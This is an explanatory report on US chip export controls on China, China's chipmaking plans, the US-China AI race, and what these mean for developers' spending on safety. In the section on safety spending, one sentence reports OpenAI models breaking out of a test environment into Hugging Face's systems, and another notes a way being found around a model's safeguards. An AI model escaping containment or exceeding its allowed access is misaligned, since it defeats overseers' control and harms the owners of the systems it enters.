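# Chip export controls, China's self-reliance plans and the US-China AI race: what they do to spending on safety

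## What is in dispute: chips, industrial plans and spending on safety

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the advanced chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). China's government has made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal and is linking the country's data centres into one computing network. Companies in both countries compete to build the most capable models, and they also decide how much time and money to spend on keeping those models from doing harm. Informed people disagree about whether the restrictions leave developers more room for caution or less, partly because they disagree about the chips and about what China would have done without the restrictions.

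### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. AI models mostly multiply big tables of numbers, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). An AI chip does this far faster than an ordinary computer processor because it has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, while an ordinary processor has fewer, more versatile cores. The chips of Nvidia, the American market leader, descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally used to draw images for video games. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. At the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown of costs, between 54% and 62% of the money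 goes on computing.

A processor can only work on data that has reached it. High-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked right beside the processor, supplies that data quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that in Nvidia's best data-centre chips, calculating speed at the 16-bit precision common in AI doubled about every 1.4 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. Memory has become the tighter limit, which helps explain why the United States controls sales of both memory and processors to China.

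### Training a model and running it

To train a model, a developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers (parameters), feeds it text, and corrects the numbers slightly after each batch until the model predicts well. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters, more than one chip's memory can hold, so engineers split the model and the data across many chips. Each chip must finish its share and exchange results with the others before the next correction can begin.

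*Agora* (2026), a paper on training models over the internet, reports that Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, roughly one every three hours. Chips exchange data at hundreds of gigabytes a second within a server but only tens between servers, and without careful design the processors sit idle while data travels. Ten thousand chips scattered over fifty small sites are therefore much less useful for training than ten thousand in one well-wired building. Frontier training runs also last for months, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026).

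Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, uses hardware differently from training. The model's parameters no longer change, and each copy answers requests on a small group of chips without keeping in step with the other copies, so an operator can spread the work over many sites and older hardware. One answer takes little computation, but a service with millions of users needs an enormous number of chips, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help, need even more. A country short of chips has fewer clusters big enough to train the largest models and less capacity to run them for users.

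### From design to data centre

American firms lead in chip design, the first step in the supply chain. Nvidia chips accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips. China's main designer is Huawei, whose Ascend series made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

Most of these companies own no chip factory. They send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. American controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it now relies on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. The best process SMIC runs at any scale is in the generation labelled 7 nanometres (lower numbers mean newer processes and denser circuits). *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a comparison of the two countries' technology industries by the research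 firm Rhodium Group, estimates that TSMC's capacity in newer generations alone is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC.

Much of that gap exists because China cannot buy one type of machine. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet machines. These cannot be converted into the newer kind, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. SMIC can print finer patterns with the older machines, but then more of the chips on each wafer are defective.

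The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung hold about 85% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, and the American firm Micron holds the rest. TSMC packages the memory with the processor. The United States bars sales of this memory to China, so Huawei has been drawing on stockpiles. Its future output depends on ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese firm that aimed to begin mass production of an older version in 2026. Rhodium Group regards that plan as unproven and expects memory to limit Chinese chip output even if SMIC does well.

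The data centre comes last. It houses thousands of chips that share power, cooling and fast connections. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that one site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion and need as much electricity as the population of Seattle. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's GPU clusters and China held 15%. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's incomplete count of chip purchases. Such companies rent out much of their compute, so a developer can use chips that it could not legally import.

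China's strengths are in refined materials and electricity. It leads in refining 19 of 20 strategic materials, and by 2030 it should have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres if they use American hardware, more than double what Rhodium Group projects for the United States. With Chinese hardware, the figure would be about 110 gigawatts, because Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing power.

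American firms dominate both ends of the supply chain, and companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea control much of the middle. Washington can deny China advanced chips only as long as those countries' governments and firms cooperate.

### What an export licence decides

An export licence is a government permit for a sale abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system for goods with both civilian and military uses, in consultation with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy (Congressional Research Service, 2022). BIS announces in advance the standards it will use to judge each class of application, and most of the argument over chips is about those standards.

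Under a "presumption of denial", regulators refuse a licence unless the applicant can show an exceptional reason. Fenwick, a law firm, describes refusal under this policy as almost certain. The chip bans reported in newspapers are usually licence requirements with this presumption. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the "prohibition" on high-bandwidth memory in these terms.

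On 15 January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's newest, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, subject to conditions. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each licence application on its facts and may still refuse it. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the text of the rule, BIS estimated that the change would bring in 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. The H200 still fell under a presumption of denial if the buyer was a Chinese company's data centre outside China.

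BIS has since targeted remote access, the renting of computing power over a network from chips in another country. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and BIS also promises to review these applications case by case. The rule's strictness depends on the officials who read the applications, since case-by-case review can mean approving nearly all of them or almost none.

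### The developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the most capable level. Epoch AI tracks five of them in the United States: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The most important in China are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu AI (GLM), though Tencent and ByteDance also build models. The American companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access, while the Chinese companies have published many of theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

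### What counts as spending on safety

In 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Safety investment is what a developer gives up to make such events less likely or less harmful. Outsiders have no budget figures for it that they can compare. They could count other things instead, but developers disclose these very unevenly.

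| What one could count | What developers usually publish |
|---|---|
| Staff who work mainly on safety, as a share of research staff | Scattered remarks about team size, with no common definition of a safety job |
| Share of compute that goes to safety research and testing | An occasional pledge, but no regular accounts |
| Weeks that testers had the finished model before release | Test results, in a report that accompanies the model, mostly without dates |
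| Releases that the developer delayed, cut back or cancelled over safety | The cases it chooses to announce, plus some that reach the press |

The share of compute that goes to safety would be the most informative of these measures, since compute is more than half of what the companies spend, but it is also the hardest to find out. Not every company publishes even its total compute. Epoch AI estimates each American developer's total from disclosures about power capacity, financial filings and analysts' estimates, and its figure combines research, training and inference. It is also hard to separate safety work from product development. Training a model on human feedback can make it refuse dangerous requests and can also make it a better product, and a company may book the cost under whichever heading suits it.

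Delays are easier to see but hard to interpret. Outsiders may never learn that a company quietly dropped a model, and a delay it announces may also serve as publicity. Some withdrawals are not the developer's choice. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model days after launch in 2026 when someone found a way around its safeguards, and Rhodium Group attributes the shutdown to export controls. A suspension imposed by a government is weak evidence of how much money a company would choose to give up to be cautious.

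### How controls could reach the safety budget

The argument that chip controls affect safety has three steps. The controls change China's plans, and those plans change how far ahead American developers expect to be in a few years. The size of that lead, together with the hostility between the two governments, then changes how much time and compute developers on both sides give to safety. Each step could fail or have the opposite effect to the one the policy's designers intended.

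There is decent evidence that the controls have influenced China's plans. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads the plan's drive to pool computing power as a response to the controls, because a country that cannot buy enough chips tries to waste fewer. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society observes that the previous plan, written before the main controls, treated chips as ordinary industrial upgrading, whereas the new plan stresses breaking bottlenecks. The controls may not fully explain this change, because generative AI took off between the two plans and would have moved chips up the agenda anyway. The forum's editors also note that China's ambitions in high technology go back decades.

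The effect of export controls on the US lead over China depends on the time frame. Controls reduce the compute that Chinese developers can use now, which directly widens the gap, whatever Beijing plans. If they also push China to build a chip industry it would otherwise have neglected, the gap could narrow later, so a policy that works in 2027 might be counterproductive by 2035.

The least settled question is how a lead affects a company's behaviour. A company that is a year ahead can delay a model for two months of testing and still be first, but it can also use the year to extend its lead. A company that is behind may skip tests to catch up, and if it is short of chips, every hour they spend on testing is an hour lost to training. On the index that Rhodium Group uses, every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, so the rival an American developer fears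 most from month to month is probably another American developer, and a longer lead over China would not change that.

The effects of hostility are also mixed. According to Rhodium Group, the hacking abilities of the newest models have pushed Washington and Beijing towards common rules on who may use such models, but have also strengthened calls in Washington for tighter controls on China.

Four positions have grown out of these uncertainties:

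- Those who would deny China advanced chips hold that the restrictions protect an American lead, and that a secure lead gives developers time to be careful.
- Those who would sell China older chips, as the rule of January 2026 allows under conditions, expect the sales to keep Chinese developers on American technology and to weaken the market for Huawei's.
- Those who favour self-reliance, above all the Chinese government, argue that a country whose rival can cut off its chips has to make its own.
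- Those who want to limit the race by agreement think that neither country will slow down alone, so the two governments must settle on limits that each can check.

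## The case for denying China advanced chips

Supporters of denying China advanced chips start by comparing the two countries' resources for AI. China has excellent AI researchers and a lively start-up scene. Its companies can train on the same data as American ones, and in 2024 it generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reviewed these resources in December 2025 and concluded that compute, where the United States is far ahead, had been America's "one true advantage".

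Compute is also the easiest item on the list for Washington to withhold. With the help of a few allies, it can stop chips from reaching China, and China cannot yet replace them. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, which is 1% to 2% of estimated American production. The Atlantic Council therefore expects imported H200s to fill the gap. Chinese companies would wire them into clusters that could rival Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, at a higher price, and would compete with American cloud providers abroad. The companies would almost certainly drop Nvidia once Chinese factories had caught up.

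### Military use and time for safety

Supporters of denial want a lead for two different purposes, and public debate often runs them together.

The security argument is about what China's armed forces and intelligence services would do with the chips. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, told reporters in December 2026 that China wants them "to make sophisticated weapons", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies at public Senate hearing*. BIS gives similar reasons in its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), listing weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. The Atlantic Council says selling only to approved companies probably would not prevent military use, because China's policy of civil-military fusion gives the army access to civilian technology.

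This argument depends on the number of chips involved, not on whether AI is dangerous in itself or how American companies behave. A finished model can run on a small group of chips, so an army could make do with a few hundred smuggled ones. Denying chips to a whole country hampers the training and mass use of frontier models far more than it hampers any single weapons programme.

The safety argument is that a longer lead leaves time to make AI systems safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes it in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks democracies are unlikely to slow down while an autocracy might overtake them, but that withholding chips and chipmaking equipment would set autocracies back by a few years. Democracies could use some of that time to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish first. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the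 policy would also benefit its business.

Suppose, for illustration, that the best Chinese developer is six months behind an American one, and that denying China chips stretches the gap to twelve. If the American developer wants three more months of testing, it can take them and stay ahead with either lead. If it wants nine, perhaps for research into how its model reaches its answers, it can stay ahead only with the longer lead. Denial therefore gives American developers more time for slow precautions without falling behind a Chinese rival, but makes little difference to quick ones.

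Companies might not use the time for safety. Amodei argued in his own earlier essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can eventually help to build better AI systems. A company that believes this has a strong motive to use its lead to develop AI faster.

The two arguments also lead to different rules. A government worried about security would keep even modest numbers of chips from any buyer with military ties for as long as the rivalry lasts. One worried about safety would need only to stop Chinese developers from training frontier models for some years, and could tolerate chips used for tasks such as recommending products on shopping sites. BIS justifies its rules on security grounds, so an official could count them a success even if every American developer used the lead to develop AI faster.

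Many politicians treat America's lead in AI as a national asset. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, accused Nvidia in December 2026 of a disregard for security that "endangered America's lead in the AI race", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

### The 2022 and 2023 limits, and the chips Nvidia built to fit them

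The current export controls date from 7 October 2022, when BIS issued a rule covering advanced chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making them (*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). BIS has described the aim as restricting China's ability to buy and manufacture chips "critical for military advantage".

A rule of this kind has to define "advanced". BIS now uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

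989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length gives about the same score for both. A designer therefore cannot lower the score by quoting the speed at a different precision.

In 2022 BIS used an early version of this measure with a limit of 4,800, but a chip needed a licence only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then its standard data-centre chip, met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and later modified the H100 in much the same way to make the H800. Both new chips kept the basic calculating speed of the originals and could be sold to China without a licence.

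On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under control, and the A800 and H800 were now covered. BIS also added a lower tier, which began at a TPP of 2,400 for most chips and was stricter for those with more performance per square millimetre. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performed about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP was about 2,370, which was about half the main limit and just under the lower one.

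| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Data exchange with other chips | What brought it under control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | about 4,990 | 600 GB/s | October 2022 rule |
| A800 | 312 × 16 | about 4,990 | 400 GB/s | October 2023 rule |
| H100 | 989 × 16 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | October 2022 rule |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | about 2,370 | 900 GB/s | A separate restriction in April 2025 |

When any fixed limit stands between a chip company and a large market, the company will build a chip that scores just below the limit and put its effort into whatever the limit leaves out. In 2022, slowing the links between chips did the least damage to performance. In 2023 Nvidia had to cut computing speed itself, but it kept the fast links and gave the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100. Running a model depends heavily on memory, so the H20 was better at it than its TPP suggests.

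Nvidia designed chips that complied with both rules, but the second rule seems to have done much more than the first. The A800, made to comply with the first rule, lost a third of the A100's link speed. The H20, made to comply with the second, lost 85% of the H100's calculating speed, which is a severe handicap for training.

### Equipment, memory and the worldwide rule

Keeping finished chips out of China won't achieve much in the long run if China can make its own. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory. These rules go further than denying China a product. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, says they aim to impair China's domestic chip industry as well as delay its advanced AI.

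Much of the equipment and most of the memory come from abroad, so an ordinary American export rule would not have covered them. BIS instead used foreign direct product rules, which extend American jurisdiction to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) was issued with a second rule that added more companies to the Entity List, the American trade blacklist. The equipment controls also have senior support in the Trump administration. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that they were crucial and that the American lead "has to be sustained", according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

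The Biden administration published two more rules in its last days. The AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the export of some models' parameters. A day later BIS published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which dealt with contract chipmakers such as TSMC. Under that rule, BIS presumes a chip made on an advanced process is meant for data centres, and so needs a licence, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

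Companies and allied governments protested against the worldwide rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The decision left a gap that had been open since 2023. By then BIS had forbidden unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it had not said whether renting out computing time counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

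### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS targeted this trade with its remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open to public comment until 19 January 2027. The rule's two main parts cover data centres and countries.

The licence requirement for data centres applies when the supplier knows that a site sells, or will sell, large amounts of compute to Chinese customers. It also covers customers from every other country under an American arms embargo, and from Macau. It looks to where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the conditions:

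- The limit is 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several that share work. Access through a middleman counts.
- Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.
- Chips that are already installed can come under the rule. If a data centre later starts selling more than the limit to Chinese companies, it needs permission.
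- Data centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence, which means until 17 February 2027. BIS warns that they otherwise "face future export restrictions".
- Compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, is exempt if the company files a notice with BIS.

The limit is easier to grasp in chips. Divided by the H100's TPP, it comes to

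12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of about 750 chips of either type. Meta's cluster for Llama 3 405B was nearly 22 times as large, and at the same efficiency 760 chips would need more than three years to do what it did in 54 days. The rule therefore prevents Chinese developers from renting enough chips for frontier-scale training unless BIS grants a licence, but they can still rent enough for smaller experiments. They could perhaps also rent just under the limit at each of several unconnected sites, which would be of little use for training a large model but quite useful for running one.

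The part about countries adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips will be diverted. Such a requirement already applied to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500. BIS will judge applications case by case and consider how well each country enforces export controls. It also threatens import restrictions and blacklisting for governments that tolerate evasion.

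American operators are exempt from this country requirement. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report on the parties, product, quantity and destination. The exemption does not cover the separate control on data centres, which applies wherever the data centre is.

The rule also gives contract chipmakers fewer ways to show that a chip is not meant for data centres. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that chip designers from Israel and other countries outside a favoured group face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

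BIS may have trouble defending part of this. It maintains that renting compute to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a position Morrison Foerster calls contestable. BIS had earlier advised companies that the service of providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. A data-centre operator that took BIS to court could cite that record.

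### Can the rules keep up with evasion?

Critics of denial can use this history to argue that by the time officials understand one workaround, companies have usually moved on to another. The A800 stayed on sale for about a year before BIS closed the gap. Remote access lasted just over three years, long enough for an industry to grow up around it. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated that rented compute could make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026.

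Supporters reply that if China is getting around the controls, the controls should be tightened. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants to close three routes at once: sales of chips to China, sales of the equipment for making them, and chips that go missing after they leave the United States. Supporters can also point out that even with workarounds, such as training on H20s or renting a cluster in Malaysia, a Chinese company was still worse off than an American company that could buy H100s.

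The delay on remote access was long partly for political reasons. For the last 18 months of the delay, the gap stayed open because the administration had dropped the worldwide rule without replacing it. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the replacement. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The delay is therefore poor evidence that officials cannot keep up.

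But it is decent evidence that they often will not. Denial forbids profitable sales, so the sellers oppose it. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, said in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill to give American buyers priority for AI chips. That bill was dropped from the defence package in 2025. Supporters of denial need a government that will resist this pressure for as long as they want the lead to last.

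### Since late November 2026

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put seven Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that investigators suspected of diverting chips to China. US officials also suspect that a former Megaspeed executive, who had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, worked for Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, China denies that she is a spy, and Huang says he did not believe she was one.

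The affair led two House committees to question Huang behind closed doors on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter said that the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia its draft conditions for H200 sales, and that Nvidia had passed on edits from Alibaba and ByteDance. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* notes that it is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits.

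Huang testified on 3 December at a public Senate Banking Committee hearing called "Protecting America's AI Advantage". He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with the law. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December. Lutnick had withdrawn from a public hearing and agreed to testify in private, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Frustration mounts on Capitol Hill* (2026).

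The hearings coincided with a change that could matter more. Also on 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, describes what each would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips. Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, described the ban as permanent.
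- The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then impose controls on foreign suppliers. A late change lets companies such as ASML service restricted machines in China if they obtain American permission, where the earlier text would have forbidden it.
- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to carry a means of tracking their location or inventory.

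The administration already keeps Blackwell chips out of China, so the first bill would mainly stop a president from reversing that policy during the ban. The bill seems to leave the older H200 to case-by-case licensing. The tracking requirement would be a newer kind of measure. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But in the week of the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to install software that locates its chips.

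As of 4 December 2026 Congress had not voted on the final defence act, which it has passed every year for half a century. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, plans more public hearings then, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

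## The case for selling China older chips

Jensen Huang has argued for years that keeping Nvidia's chips out of China helps Huawei more than it helps the United States. He has called the controls a "failure" that made Huawei Nvidia's main Chinese rival, according to Hawkins's *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (2025). In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News reported in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia stands to gain from selling to China, but by the end of 2025 the Trump administration had accepted much of Huang's reasoning.

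Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the new policy in a BIS press release, saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump, who gave jobs, manufacturing and money for taxpayers as his reasons.

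The main argument for selling China older chips is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Engineers who train models on Nvidia chips write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its processors. A company that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to rewrite and retest much of that code. The longer a Chinese developer stays with Nvidia, the more code it has to move, and the less its engineers do to find and fix faults in Huawei's software. Washington could still cut off the supply later.

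Supporters also expect the sales to deprive Huawei of money for its next chips and to help pay for American research. The Huawei argument is weaker than it looks. The Atlantic Council, which opposes the sales, notes that Chinese factories cannot make enough chips to meet domestic demand. While that lasts, Huawei can probably sell every chip it makes, and imported H200s would reduce its prices more than its orders.

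A chip sold to China has to be good enough to give Chinese developers a reason to prefer it to Huawei's, but not so good that it closes their gap with American developers. Officials decided to allow the H200 and hold back the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations, an approach that Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* calls "managed access."

### America's own industrial policy

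The policy has roots in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. The plan is an industrial policy, meaning that the government helps companies in an industry it considers vital to build and sell. China does this with subsidies, official targets and domestic-content rules, which require a set share of equipment to come from Chinese suppliers. The American plan relies more on faster permits for data centres and chip factories, federal land to build them on, and help with exports.

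The plan directs the Commerce Department to put together "full-stack" export packages for allies and partners, combining chips with models, software and technical standards. The White House reasoned that countries that build on American products will keep buying them, and that countries that cannot get them will turn to China. The plan also calls for tighter enforcement of the chip controls, including ways to check where exported chips are, and for new controls on components of chipmaking machines. It recommends research into understanding and controlling AI systems, though most of the plan is about building faster.

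The export packages were for friendly countries. With the H200, the administration applied the same reasoning to China, the target of its enforcement measures. JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes the January 2026 rule and the accompanying tariff as part of one strategy to spread American technology and give the government a direct share of the proceeds. The tariff has broad exemptions for American data centres and start-ups.

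An ally with no AI chip industry of its own loses little by relying on Nvidia, but China has Huawei and wants to be self-sufficient.

### The H20: banned in April, released in July

The administration first reopened the Chinese market with a much weaker chip, the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the administration had blocked H20 sales by requiring a licence, and Nvidia assumed the orders were lost. Throughout the trade talks with Beijing that followed, Trump's team insisted that the H20 was not up for discussion.

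On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to approve its licences after all. AMD received similar assurances for its MI308. According to Hawkins, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then acknowledged that the H20 had been "a negotiating chip" in the talks, in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth minerals. The US government also claimed a 15% share of the revenue from the sales.

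Beijing resisted the H20's return. In August 2025 Chinese regulators steered state-backed bodies and infrastructure projects away from the chip, and buyers cancelled many contracts, according to Tom's Hardware. The Atlantic Council goes further and says that the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, banned Chinese firms from buying it, citing security concerns. The think tank could not tell whether President Xi Jinping wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers or was holding out for something better, which came soon afterwards.

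Huang and Kessler argue mostly about markets, but selling H200s also affects safety, because using them to train models in China shortens the American lead. In exchange, Washington could threaten to stop the supply if Chinese developers took reckless risks. In 2025 it used that kind of control to get minerals, which is some evidence of how it would use China's dependence on American chips.

### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

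On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its MI325X, to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government (JD Supra). The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's. Trump said Xi had "responded positively". The Atlantic Council notes that on the morning of the announcement, federal prosecutors in Houston publicised their disruption of an operation to smuggle H100s and H200s.

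The rule that BIS issued in January covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 passes comfortably. AMD's MI325X, which performs about 1,307 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, only just fits:

1,307 × 16 ≈ 20,900

BIS also required that the chip already be on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, which ruled out chips designed for the Chinese market, such as the A800 and H20.

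To have an application judged case by case, the exporter must certify several things:

- Its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
- The sale will not delay any American order, or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will check every shipment there before export. The laboratory may test a representative sample and may have no financial interest in the deal.
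- The buyer will screen its own customers and stop unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely. The exporter also has to list remote users linked to China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The cap applies to each product separately. To send 600,000 H200s to China, Nvidia must have shipped 1.2 million of them to American users. Those users are moving to Blackwell, so American H200 shipments, and therefore the cap, will probably grow slowly.

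The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its 25% as an import duty. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips enter the United States for testing before they go on to China. Sellers can't easily skip the US stop, because BIS still presumes it will deny a license when the same chips would reach China from a third country, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

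It is less clear how carefully BIS applied the conditions. Three people told The Information that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD all received approvals, although the Pentagon lists them as companies with ties to China's military. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the Commerce Department conducted any serious security review (Korea JoongAng Daily, *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*). Nvidia says the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*).

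### How many chips arrived

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. Licensing records are normally confidential, but Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released these figures on 19 November 2026. Approvals are a poor guide to how many chips China received. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists approvals for 75,000 Nvidia H200s each for Alibaba and ByteDance and a further 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent, all still marked "not shipped".

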